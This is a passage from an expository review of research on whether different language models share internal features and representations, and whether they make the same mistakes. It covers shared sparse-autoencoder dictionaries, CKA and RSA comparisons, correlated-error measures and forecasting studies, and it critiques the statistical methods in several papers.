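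Checking whether a feature has a sensible description is a poor way to tell real features from accidental ones, and checking whether it reappears with another seed is a better test. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, many features still got high scores for their descriptions, but few reappeared with another seed. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a similar finding by Korznikov and others, in which random features scored as well as trained ones on automatic interpretation.

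### One dictionary for several models

If separate SAEs divide up the same space differently, matching them afterwards will always miss some common structure. An alternative is to train one dictionary on several models at once. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* did this with an SAE that takes in the vectors of any one network and reconstructs those of all the others. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) developed a version for language models that use different tokens, and trained it on four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters (Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B). Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four share one numbered list of 32,768 features.

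Training requires vectors from all four models for the same piece of text, but the models may divide text differently. One may treat "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". A program goes through the four models' tokens in parallel and, where they differ, keeps extending the shortest piece until all four match. It then takes each model's vector at the last token of the piece, when every model has processed the whole piece. In 93 per cent of cases, a single token from each model was enough. The program failed on 9 of about 11,500 chunks of text, mainly because of scripts such as Khmer and very long strings of digits.

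At each position, the SAE has to choose 128 features for all four models together. If *a*<sub>m</sub> is the list of activations that model *m*'s encoder computes, the chosen features are

TopK( Σ<sub>m</sub> *a*<sub>m</sub> / ‖*a*<sub>m</sub>‖ ),

that is, those with the largest sums after each list has been scaled to the same length. The scaling matters because typical vector lengths differed by a factor of about a thousand between the models. When Ognev and colleagues left it out, Gemma alone contributed 93 per cent of the total and so determined nearly every choice.

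Two further rules link the models. Each decoder has to reconstruct its own model's vector both from that model's activations and from those of every other model. Half of the time, a single randomly picked model determines which features are used, so that the finished SAE also works when only one model is running.

SharedSAE explained an average of 80.3 per cent of the variance when used with one model at a time. Four separate SAEs explained 83.1 per cent, so SharedSAE kept 96.6 per cent of their performance. When 128 features were selected separately for each model, an average of 59 were the same for all four, compared with about 3 by chance. Those shared features alone explained 72.5 per cent of the variance.

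The researchers also measured how strongly a feature's activations in one model correlate with the same feature's activations in another. For separate SAEs, they used the best-matching feature.

| What they compared | Median correlation |
|---|---|
| separate SAEs on different models | 0.45 |
| two SAEs on Qwen3 with different seeds | 0.77 |
| SharedSAE, each model choosing alone | 0.79 |

The upper two rows help with the problem that Paulo and Belrose raised, because they apply the same measure across models and across seeds. If the SAEs caused the whole mismatch, SAEs on different models should match about as well as SAEs on the same model. They match much less well, so something about the models must also contribute. The models may still have the same concepts, but with different prominence, which could lead SAEs to favour different axes. The comparison across seeds uses only one pair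 of SAEs, both trained on one model.

### How much of the agreement comes from training?

SharedSAE's score of 0.79 is harder to interpret because its training rewards agreement between models. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that it directly optimises two of their three criteria, that the models choose the same features and that the activations correlate. It does not optimise the third, that a feature has the same meaning in every model. In an earlier, smaller version, removing the requirement that each model's activations reconstruct the other models' vectors lowered the median correlation from 0.87 to 0.70. That requirement therefore accounts for part of the agreement, and the joint choice of features still encouraged agreement after it was removed.

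The evidence that few features are specific to one model has the same weakness. Ognev and colleagues found only 24 features that were active in one model and practically never in the others, 21 of them in Gemma. But a feature that occurs in only one model can't help to reconstruct the rest, so training discourages such features. Their search also showed that small samples can make shared features look specific to one model. Of 1,397 features that seemed specific to one model in a sample of 20,000 tokens, 497 turned out to be shared in a sample of 100,000. Lan and colleagues matched features on 30,000 tokens or fewer, so they may have missed partners for rare features.

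A better test is to add a model that had no influence on the dictionary. Ognev and colleagues trained SharedSAE on three of the four models, froze the result, and then trained only an encoder and a decoder for the fourth, repeating this with each model in turn. The added model reached 97 to 98 per cent of the explained variance of its separate SAE. Hunyuan-1.8B, from another company, fully matched its separate SAE when they added it to the four-model dictionary. The dictionary is therefore unlikely to be merely a compromise between the models it was trained on.

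Even so, the new encoder learns to fit the list of features it is given, and for a model with vectors of 2,048 numbers, it has about 67 million weights to do this. The result shows that a common dictionary can describe all these models, but not that each model uses these features in its own computations or that an SAE trained on that model alone would have found them.

Two models can also have different conceptual structures even if they share a dictionary of features, because the same feature can have more weight in one model than in the other. The habitat and ancestry models, for example, could share a feature for "lives in the sea". It would be active for the dolphin, penguin and sea turtle in both models, but ten times as strongly in the habitat model. Its activations in the two models would correlate perfectly, yet no animal has the same nearest neighbour in both.

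### One set of labels for several models

Shared features would be useful in practice because researchers would only have to label them once. At present, every new model needs its own SAE, and someone has to describe thousands or even millions of features. With a shared dictionary, a label such as "drug-related terms" would apply to every model attached to it. Ognev and colleagues added models in runs that each took between 45 and 67 minutes on one graphics processor. Researchers could also use the dictionary to list which concepts two models activate for the same article, without prompting either model to write an ontology.

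To test whether labels carry over from one model to another, the researchers had a language model describe 100 features and scored how well each description fitted the feature's activations in each model. They kept only the descriptions that scored at least 0.9 out of 1 for clarity in at least one model, which was about 17 per cent of them. These averaged 0.85 across all four models, but that average includes the models in which they had qualified, so the score for the others alone must be somewhat lower. Descriptions were no clearer with separate SAEs, so the problem seems to be automatic labelling in general rather than the shared dictionary.

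When the researchers described each feature separately for each model, the descriptions usually agreed. One feature got the label "marijuana or drug-related terms" in Qwen3 and "food or drug-related terms" in OLMo. Another responded to the word "should" in all four models.

The descriptions of features matched across models better than their effects did. Researchers can strengthen or remove a feature while a model is running and observe how its output changes. A feature with a clear description in one model nearly always had a clear one in the others (a correlation of 0.93), but the scores for whether changing the feature had the described effect had a correlation of only 0.37. In many cases, strengthening the same feature pushed the models towards the same concept, but strengthening features that detect a particular token did not.

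The same caution applies to two SAEs on a single model. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends checking whether matched features have the same effect on the output, as well as whether their directions are similar. In the image model DINOv2, a higher share of matched pairs passed this check in layer 11 than in layer 6. A label written for a feature in one model may accurately describe what the matching feature responds to in another, but anyone who wants to change a model's behaviour by suppressing that feature has to test the effect in each model.

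## Do models with similar representations reason and answer alike?

Models with similar internal vectors may not behave alike, since two models can share a feature and still react differently when researchers strengthen it. *Representational similarity* is how alike two models' internal vectors are, and *functional similarity* is how alike their outputs are. Researchers sometimes use one as a proxy for the other. For example, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) cites an argument that similar mistakes can be a proxy for similar internal mechanisms, because models with similar mechanisms make similar mistakes.

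### The same output from different vectors

The ancestry model of the six animals represents the ostrich as (6, 1), and the habitat model represents it as (6, 10). Suppose the next layer of the ancestry model adds the first number to five times the second, which gives 6 + 5 × 1 = 11, and the next layer of the habitat model adds the first number to half the second, which gives 6 + 0.5 × 10 = 11. The two models' results then match for each of the six animals, although no animal has the same nearest neighbour in both models.

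Models with identical representations can also give different outputs. Suppose two models both have the ancestry model's vectors, but one passes only the first number in each vector to its output and the other passes only the second. CKA between their vectors is 1, yet one model's output separates birds from mammals and the other's separates land animals from sea animals.

The next layer's weights can undo any reversible change to a layer's vectors, as Kornblith and colleagues pointed out. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) work out how much freedom this leaves in networks with two linear layers. They describe every set of weights that solves a given task perfectly and find that the vectors between the two layers can take almost any arrangement. For a task about items' places in a hierarchy, they picked weights that arranged the items' vectors in the shape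 of an elephant, and the network still solved the task.

They also ask what would rule out such solutions. Good generalisation doesn't, and neither does robustness to noisy inputs, but robustness to small errors in the weights does. A network with two single-number weights shows why. It returns its input unchanged if the weights are 1 and 1, or 10 and 0.1. If each weight has a small random error with variance σ², the expected squared error for an input of 1 is about

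σ² (*w*<sub>1</sub>² + *w*<sub>2</sub>²),

which is 2σ² for the first pair and 100σ² for the second. Braun and colleagues prove that networks robust to such errors must have a pattern of similarities that the training data fully determine. The same is true of the solutions with the smallest weights, and many training recipes penalise large weights. Equal function may therefore often come with similar vectors in practice, even though it doesn't have to. The proofs cover only linear networks with two layers, but simulations with nonlinear networks support them.

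*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity, which seems to contradict this. But it defines representational similarity more strictly, by how well one can reconstruct the whole input. Anything that follows from the input is then available from both models' vectors. The guarantee only covers what later layers could extract, so two models can still extract different things.

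*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so the picture shows the output for every possible input. One network came from Picbreeder, an experiment in open-ended evolution, and the other from ordinary training on the finished picture. In the trained network, information about a single concept was split between unconnected parts, and changing one property of the picture tended to disturb others. The evolved network had much less of both problems. Two networks with identical outputs can therefore respond differently to further changes. But language models all learn by similar methods, which are very unlike Picbreeder's search, so two language models may differ less.

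### Sixteen models and 800 problems

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) tested whether language models with similar representations also reason similarly. They studied 16 instruction-tuned models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, using 200 problems each from tests of school mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. They recorded the vector for the last token of each problem at every layer, before the model had written anything. Most of the results come from the 14 smaller models, which form 91 pairs.

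| What they measured | Result |
|---|---|
| CKA on the 201 problems that at most 4 of the 14 models solved | 0.897 |
| CKA on the 224 problems that at least 10 models solved | 0.830 |
| CKA in layers before a probe can predict correctness | 0.875 |
| CKA in the layers after that point | 0.274 |
| accuracy of a correctness probe on another model | 66% |
| answers that changed after removing the probe's information | 1.5% to 5.5% |

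The models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong. Adding the two largest models hardly changed this result (0.901 on hard problems and 0.839 on easy ones), and four models without instruction training showed a stronger effect. The gap was 0.110 for science and 0.084 for misconceptions, but only 0.007 for common sense. The pattern reversed in mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that models that succeed at arithmetic have to work alike because it allows few correct methods, whereas other subjects allow many. They acknowledge that they proposed this explanation after seeing the results.

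One proposed explanation for why hard problems make models more alike is that models spread their attention more evenly over them, which leaves less room for differences. In six models, attention was more spread out on problems that fewer models solved, with correlations between −0.41 and −0.48. But attention can also spread further in a longer text, and the analysis doesn't separate length from difficulty.

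The *probe* in the table is a simple classifier that predicts from a model's vector whether the model will answer correctly. Usama and Chang divided each model's layers at the point where the probe first did better than chance. They interpret the fall in CKA from 0.875 to 0.274 as a sign that models take in a problem similarly but produce their answers differently. They then applied each model's probe to the other models. To test whether the models use the information the probe detects, they removed it from the vectors and counted how many answers changed. Few answers changed, so they conclude that the models share information about correctness without relying on it.

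### Chance levels and untrained networks

The study uses ordinary CKA, which gives high scores by chance in small samples. Random vectors of 4,096 numbers, the same length as Mistral-7B's, have an expected score of about 0.95 in both difficulty groups, higher than either reported score. The chance level for real vectors must be lower, but the paper doesn't report it. Usama and Chang argue that centering the vectors and checking nearest neighbours reduces the problem, but centering doesn't remove this bias.

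The neighbour check is more convincing. The models shared 64.5 per cent of nearest neighbours on hard problems and 58.4 per cent on easy ones, while chance would give at most 5 per cent. The difference between hard and easy problems therefore seems real when all four subjects are pooled. The paper gives the number of neighbours as 5 in one place and 10 in another, with identical results, so one of those numbers is probably an error.

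The results for single subjects are less secure because the groups are smaller, and chance CKA is higher in smaller groups. If the models' vectors vary along 50 independent directions, chance CKA is 0.63 for 30 problems and 0.34 for 100. If only a few science problems were hard and only a few mathematics problems were easy, the smaller group would get the higher score in both subjects, which is the pattern Usama and Chang found. They report the number of problems at each difficulty level only for all 800 combined, so we can't tell whether this happened. The same doubt applies to their finding that CKA was higher on problems where two models gave different answers (0.951) than on problems where they gave the same answer (0.906).

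The fall to 0.274 after the dividing point is hard to reconcile with the paper's other CKA figures, which are 0.944 for middle layers and 0.917 for deep ones. The dividing point also may not mark where the model decides on an answer. A probe that predicts whether an answer will be right may only be detecting that the problem looks difficult, before the model has settled on an answer.

CKA was exactly 0.000 at the embedding layer, the first layer. Usama and Chang attribute this to the models' different vocabularies. A more likely reason is that every prompt ended with the same token. At this layer, that token has the same vector for every prompt, so nothing is left after CKA subtracts the average.

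The transferred probes' 66 per cent accuracy is only about three percentage points better than always predicting each model's more common outcome, success or failure. Gemma-1-2B, for example, solved only 24.5 per cent of the problems, so always predicting failure is right 75.5 per cent of the time. Across all 14 models, this method averages 62.9 per cent. The probes could have gained the extra three points by recognising a problem's subject, if some subjects were harder than others for most models. The paper also doesn't explain how a probe for vectors of one width can work on vectors of another.

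The figure of 1.5 per cent comes from the only five problems that all 14 models solved. If the researchers tested every model on all five, it represents about one answer out of 70. The 5.5 per cent figure is more reliable, because it comes from eight models with 60 to 100 problems each. But most models found these problems easy too, and a small disturbance is unlikely to change the answer to an easy problem. Also, a model may not choose its answer using the information that predicts whether the answer will be right. A low rate of change therefore doesn't show that the shared parts of the vectors have no effect in general. The researchers also switched off attention heads one at a time, and switching off the most important one in Qwen-2.5-1.5B changed 63 per cent of the model's answers.

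Usama and Chang also compared networks with random weights. Across all 800 problems, CKA was 0.864 between these untrained networks and 0.612 between the trained ones. The untrained networks also shared more nearest neighbours (an overlap of 0.592, compared with 0.435), so the level of CKA expected by chance can't fully explain the result. They infer that most of the similarity comes from the architecture and that training makes models less alike.

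The first half of this is a useful warning that a high raw score between two trained models is no evidence that they *learned* the same thing. The second half doesn't follow so easily, because the scores don't show in what way the networks' representations are alike. Networks with random weights probably place two problems close together if the problems share many words, such as "Can a penguin fly?" and "Can a penguin swim?" Trained networks may instead group problems by subject or by answer. The trained networks' score of 0.612 could therefore reflect a learned arrangement that replaced the original one, rather than what remained of the random networks' 0.864.

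The study gives moderate support to the claim that models are more alike on hard problems. It gives much weaker support to its claims about reasoning, because it compares vectors taken before the models write the first word of an answer and never compares the steps they take to reach that answer.

### Broad agreement and close calls

Similar models can also answer differently because an answer often depends on a small distinction. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) used RSA to compare 16 models and found that they agreed less on pairs of neighbouring sentences than on all pairs. Two sentences counted as neighbours if one was among the other's nearest in at least one of the two models being compared. The correlation between models was about 0.10 when neighbours were the nearest 0.5 per cent of sentences, 0.31 for the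 nearest 20 per cent and 0.53 for all pairs.

Some of this drop is expected because comparing only close neighbours is a stricter test. Agreement also persisted in a second test that selected sentences by meaning instead of distance. Among 50 sentences with the same meaning but different wording, RSA was 0.50, about the same as among unrelated sentences (0.48). It was lower, at 0.33, among sentences with the same grammatical form but different content.

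Wu and Khosla also changed the sentences given to one model while giving the other the originals. If a change lowers the RSA score a lot, the models' agreement depended on what was changed. Changes of logical scope, such as which part of a sentence a "not" applies to, lowered the score more than changes to who did what to whom. So the agreement reflects at least some distinctions that matter for reasoning, not only the words that two sentences share.

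### Do more similar pairs behave more alike?

When two language models are both wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer. In one set of tests in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), this happened 60 per cent of the time on average. If representations matter for this, pairs of models with more similar vectors should choose the same wrong answer more often. Usama and Chang's 91 pairs of models would have allowed them to test this, but they compared kinds of problems instead.

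*Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2024) compared the representations and errors of networks that classify images and videos. For each pair of networks, it measured how similar their representations were (using CKA), how far the two failed on the same items, and how often they chose the same wrong label when both failed. Pairs with a higher CKA generally had more similar errors, and the correlations were mostly strong within a dataset but weaker across datasets. Inception, an image network whose representations differed from those of comparable networks, also tended to choose different wrong labels. However, networks of the same design resemble each other in many ways, so their similar representations may not cause the shared errors.

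For language models, the evidence is less direct. For *ReSi*, a benchmark for similarity measures, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) trained sets of ten networks that differed only in their random seed, including versions of the language models BERT and SmolLM2. They checked whether pairs with less similar vectors also made less similar predictions. The answer depends heavily on the similarity measure. According to *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, the best of the 24 measures on average, which compares nearest neighbours, ranked anywhere from 1st to 18th depending on the model and the data. A weak link between CKA and behaviour in one experiment may therefore reflect the choice of CKA more than the models themselves.

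*What if I ask in alia lingua?* (2025) compared languages within two Qwen3 models. When a model gave more similar answers in two languages, its vectors for translations of the same sentence in those languages also tended to be more similar. This is a correlation within single models, tested on a limited number of layers.

*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest positive evidence. The researchers had 23 language models play games in all 276 possible pairs, including each model with itself. In one game, a model gave a one-word hint and its partner guessed the secret word. The most similar pairs made about 66 per cent more correct guesses than the least similar. Similar pairs also earned more in games that reward cooperation, but wrote less varied stories and haiku together. These links remained after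 the researchers controlled for whether the two models were identical, belonged to the same family, shared a tokenizer or differed in size. Measuring similarity with bias-corrected versions of CKA gave the same trends.

Similarity in the first third of the layers predicted these outcomes best. Potter and colleagues think this may be because the models share an understanding of basic word meanings. The result fits poorly with the suggestion that early similarity has little to do with how models behave. But two models could guess each other's hints easily and still fail on different exam questions, so cooperating well doesn't necessarily mean answering alike.

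Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, did study failures, for 703 pairs of language models, but inferred the models' similarity from their writing. They compressed two models' replies to the same open-ended prompt, first separately and then together. If *C* is the compressed length, the distance between replies *x* and *y* is

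(*C*(*xy*) − min(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))) / max(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*)).

The distance between two models is small when their replies contain many of the same patterns, because the second model's replies then add little to the compressed length. The researchers also corrected for how often each character occurs. Pairs of models with a greater distance shared fewer failures on ten other tests, even after allowing for the models' ability and for how similar their replies were in meaning. The rank correlation between distance and shared failures averaged −0.216 and was negative on all ten tests. This accounts for less than 5 per cent of the variation in ranks. The distance is also calculated from text alone, so two models could be close and still have quite different vectors.

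## Do different models make the same mistakes?

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both answer them correctly. If each is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of the questions and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent. For two models that are right half the time, both figures are 25 per cent. To find out whether models make the same mistakes, researchers have to compare how often they get the same questions wrong with how often they would if their errors were independent.

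### Measuring shared errors

Suppose that models A and B each answer 90 of 100 four-option questions correctly, with these results:

| Outcome | Questions |
|---|---|
| both right | 85 |
| only A wrong | 5 |
| only B wrong | 5 |
| both wrong, same answer | 3 |
| both wrong, different answers | 2 |

A model's *error record* has a 1 for every question it got wrong and a 0 for every other question. The correlation between two error records is

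*r* = (*b* − *e*<sub>1</sub>*e*<sub>2</sub>) / √( *e*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *e*<sub>1</sub>) · *e*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *e*<sub>2</sub>) ),

where *e*<sub>1</sub> and *e*<sub>2</sub> are the two error rates and *b* is the share of questions that both models got wrong. Here it is (0.05 − 0.01) / 0.09 = 0.44. Independent models would miss about one question in common, and these two miss five.

This correlation does not depend on which wrong answers the models gave. Another common measure is how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. For A and B, this is 3 out of 5, or 60 per cent, compared with the 33 per cent expected if each picked a wrong option at random. But this rate does not measure how often both models are wrong. If A and B had both been wrong on only one question and given the same answer to it, the rate would be 100 per cent.

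Tieman and Markou combined the two. They divided the number of cases where both models gave the same wrong answer by the number where at least one was wrong, which gives 3/15 = 20 per cent in the example. The value they expected by chance depends on the two models' error rates and on how often the other models in the study gave the same wrong answer when they got the same question wrong. It therefore allows for questions with one especially tempting wrong option.

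*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* introduces a measure called *chance adjusted probabilistic agreement* (CAPA):

κ<sub>p</sub> = (*c*<sub>obs</sub> − *c*<sub>exp</sub>) / (1 − *c*<sub>exp</sub>).

Here *c*<sub>obs</sub> is how often the models give the same answer, right or wrong, and *c*<sub>exp</sub> is how often independent models of the same accuracy would. In the example, *c*<sub>obs</sub> is 0.88 and *c*<sub>exp</sub> is 0.9 × 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.1)/3 = 0.813, so κ<sub>p</sub> is 0.36. κ<sub>p</sub> is lower than the correlation of 0.44 because two different wrong answers count as a disagreement.

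If the models' probabilities are available, CAPA uses them instead of the final answers. For each question, it multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option and adds up the products. Suppose one model gives option A 49 per cent and option B 51 per cent, and another gives them 51 and 49. Their top answers differ even though their probabilities are nearly the same. CAPA scores their agreement on this question as 0.50.

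As a side effect, the score depends on how confident the models are. Suppose two identical models answer two-option questions, are right half the time, and always give their chosen option a probability of 80 per cent. Their κ<sub>p</sub> is only (0.68 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.36. If they gave it 100 per cent, κ<sub>p</sub> would be 1. This matters when comparing weak and strong models, which may differ in confidence.

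### Hundreds of models on the same questions

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* used answers from two public leaderboards. One, run by the company Hugging Face, had 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions, most with ten options. The other, Stanford's HELM, had 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions with four options. On the Hugging Face questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choices. On HELM the figures were 60 and 33 per cent. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5 per cent of pairs on HELM matched more often than random choices would.

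The researchers then used a regression to estimate how this rate varies with the models' characteristics. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

| Characteristic of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| same developer | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| same base architecture | +7.6 | no data |
| both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.5 |

Common origin explains only a small part of the agreement. On Hugging Face, two models of average accuracy with different developers and architectures gave the same wrong answer about 40 per cent of the time. On HELM, accuracy affected agreement much more than the developer did. A few pairs gave almost identical wrong answers, including some pairs with no known connection. When text-unicorn from Google and palmyra-x-v3 from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same answer 99.87 per cent of the time.

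*Great Models Think Alike* also reports that better models make more similar mistakes. The researchers divided 130 models from a Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy. They compared each model only with models in its group from other developers, so that models derived from one another would not distort the result. Average κ<sub>p</sub> rose with accuracy on both tests. Since κ<sub>p</sub> also rises with confidence, the measure itself could account for part of this trend, but the researchers found the same trend with other similarity measures.

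The models on these leaderboards are mostly older and weaker than today's. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested stronger ones, including GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 1,125 questions that scientists had drawn from research projects. In chemistry and physics, these four models tended to do well and badly on the same kinds of task, and the correlation between any two models' scores was above 0.8. GPT-5, for example, scored 0.85 at planning how to synthesise a molecule, but 0.23 at working out a molecule's structure from nuclear magnetic resonance data.

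In one set of 22 questions about making porous crystals called metal–organic frameworks, all four models made the same mistake on four questions, although they did fairly well overall. If each model had been right 75 per cent of the time and their errors had been independent, all four would have failed together on about 0.1 questions on average (22 × 0.25⁴). The set is small, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the shared mistakes.

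Models that get the same yes-or-no question wrong always give the same answer. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) reports that four models were all wrong on 172 of 3,000 such questions about the world's writing systems, or 5.7 per cent. If all the questions were equally hard, four independent models would each have to be wrong about 49 per cent of the time to fail together this often, which is close to guessing.

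### Hard questions and tempting answers

Models can fail together because some questions are hard for all of them. Suppose the 100 questions in the first example consist of 80 that both models always get right and 20 that each gets right half the time, independently of the other. On average, each model is then right on 80 + 10 = 90 questions, and both are wrong on 20 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5. The error correlation is 0.44, as before, although neither model's success on a given question depends on the other's.

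A tempting wrong option can also lead independent models to choose the same wrong answer. If one of three wrong options attracts 75 per cent of errors and the other two attract 12.5 per cent each, two independent models that are both wrong will agree 59 per cent of the time (0.75² + 2 × 0.125²), which is about the rate on HELM.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, test how much difference this makes. A *monoculture*, in the sense used here, is a group of models that agree more than they should. Jo and colleagues argue that "more than they should" has no meaning until someone specifies a *null model*, a description of how independent models would behave. Earlier studies had mostly used null models based on accuracy alone. Jo and colleagues added the difficulty of each question with a formula from educational testing:

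P(model *j* is right on item *i*) = Φ(*a*<sub>i</sub>θ<sub>j</sub> + *d*<sub>i</sub>).

Here θ<sub>j</sub> is the model's ability, *d*<sub>i</sub> is how easy the item is, *a*<sub>i</sub> is how strongly success on it depends on ability, and Φ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. They treated every answer option as a separate item, so *d*<sub>i</sub> also captures how tempting a wrong option is. They then subtracted the predicted probabilities from the models' actual results and checked whether the differences were still correlated between models.

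On both leaderboards, the correlations fell sharply compared with those from the null models without difficulty. Some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

This does not prove that the models are independent, because Jo and colleagues estimated difficulty from the same models whose agreement they wanted to explain. If all the models in a study share a weakness, the formula will classify the questions it affects as hard, so a monoculture is hardest to detect when every model in the study belongs to it. When they analysed only OpenAI's models on HELM, the correlation among them almost disappeared. It came back when they added other companies' models, which had correctly answered some of the questions that OpenAI's models missed. The same happened with 40 *random forests*, an older kind of prediction program, which they had trained to predict people's incomes.

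Jo and colleagues also prove that for any pattern of agreement, some null model can explain it away. In the extreme case, the null model gives each language model a probability of success of either 0 or 1 on each question, which reproduces the results exactly and leaves no correlation to explain. They conclude that researchers should choose and justify their null models in advance, and check whether their results hold under several reasonable ones.

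### What remains after allowing for difficulty

When two models on HELM are both wrong, they give the same answer about 60 per cent of the time. The objection is about whether this rate shows that the models are unusually alike. But someone who uses one model to check another's answers on such questions faces the same rate whether the questions or the models are responsible for it.

The finding that related models share more errors also holds up well. Question difficulty affects every pair of models, so it cannot easily explain why two models from one developer share more errors than two equally accurate models from different developers. Jo and colleagues found independent support for this on Hugging Face. When they described each model by two abilities instead of one, the models formed two clusters, which roughly matched their families and contributors rather than strengths in different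 subjects. On HELM, one ability was enough, and Jo and colleagues could not determine whether its models are independent or too similar for the method to separate.

*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026), a smaller study of 24 models, supports the same conclusion. Ali looked for groups of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the answer options, the pattern followed the letter rather than the question, and it depended on a single small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Ali then counted a question as correct only if a model got it right in every rotation. This left barely more structure than chance would produce, and Ali traced what remained to Llama-3.2-1B and two pairs of nearly identical models.

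However, letter preferences do not explain all the errors shared by models from different companies. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared GPT and Claude models on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Two of the three Claude models chose the same wrong options as the GPT models more often than expected, even after Ding allowed for how often each model gave each wrong answer overall. But this part of the study was exploratory, and options that are tempting on particular questions could still produce the result.

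The claim that better models make more similar mistakes is less secure. Strong models fail mainly on the hardest questions. If these also have the most tempting wrong options, the rate of identical errors will rise with accuracy even if strong models are no more alike than weaker ones. *Correlated Errors* acknowledges that its measure does not account for this. *Great Models Think Alike* provides some evidence against this explanation, since it found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. But when Jo and colleagues accounted for question difficulty, most of the correlation by that study's measure disappeared. They did not report whether the remaining correlation grows with accuracy, which would test the claim directly.

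### Forecasts of real events

Some of the strongest evidence for shared errors seems to come from forecasts, which, unlike multiple-choice tests, have no fixed set of wrong answers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on 568 already resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each model's error on a question was its forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlations between the models' errors were 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini, and Spiro describes the three models as in effect "a single oracle with noise".

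Spiro warns that the models' training text may have included the outcomes of some questions, since the models date from around 2024 and 2025 and some questions were resolved as early as 2019. To check this, Spiro flagged every question on which all three models were correct with a probability above 0.95 or below 0.05. Removing these questions, which made up 27.1 per cent of the total, raised the average correlation from 0.77 to 0.78. The filter cannot catch outcomes that were in the training text of only one or two of the models, and it probably removes some questions that were merely easy.

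The way Spiro calculates errors is a more serious problem. Every model's error on a question contains the same outcome, so the errors correlate even if the forecasts have nothing in common. Suppose that two people pick random probabilities between 0 and 1, and half of the events happen. The outcomes have a variance of 1/4 and the forecasts a variance of 1/12, so the correlation between the two people's errors is

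(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75.

Random guesses therefore give about the same correlation as Spiro's models. On the unflagged questions, two of the models did little better than a forecaster with no information, although the models were not guessing at random on the full set. The *Brier score* is the average squared error, so lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25. GPT-4o scored 0.242 and Gemini 0.248, compared with 0.100 for the combined forecasts of Metaculus users. Removing questions that the models got right makes these scores worse than they would be on a random selection.

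Spiro notes that individual people's errors typically correlate at only 0.1 to 0.3, but this range comes from earlier research, not from these questions. A fairer test would correlate the models' forecasts separately for events that happened and events that did not, so that the shared outcome does not affect the correlation. The résumé data in *Correlated Errors* have the same weakness. The researchers had 20 models rate how well résumés fit job descriptions, then correlated the differences between each model's rating and a person's. Any oddity in the person's rating therefore appears in the errors of both models being compared.

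All three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. This doesn't affect the correlations, which don't depend on averages. The models may share a real bias, but a forecaster who always says 50 per cent would also overestimate if fewer than half of the events happened.

### Questions without a right answer

Different models can also give similar answers to requests that have no wrong answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as to write a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers from each model to each request. They used another model to turn every answer into a vector and measured the cosine similarity between the vectors. For each pair of models, the average similarity between their answers to the same request was between 0.71 and 0.82. Some answers shared whole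 phrases. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success, two Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

Random pairs of answers had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, but most of these pairs answered different requests, and Jiang and colleagues say that this is not a matched baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compares answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the lowest average similarities between models in Jiang and colleagues' study.

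Between 20 and 32 per cent of the pairs with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8. The original study reported 61 per cent, which is still two to three times as high. But that figure comes from comparing answers from the same model, so it is better evidence that each model's answers are repetitive than that different models give similar answers.

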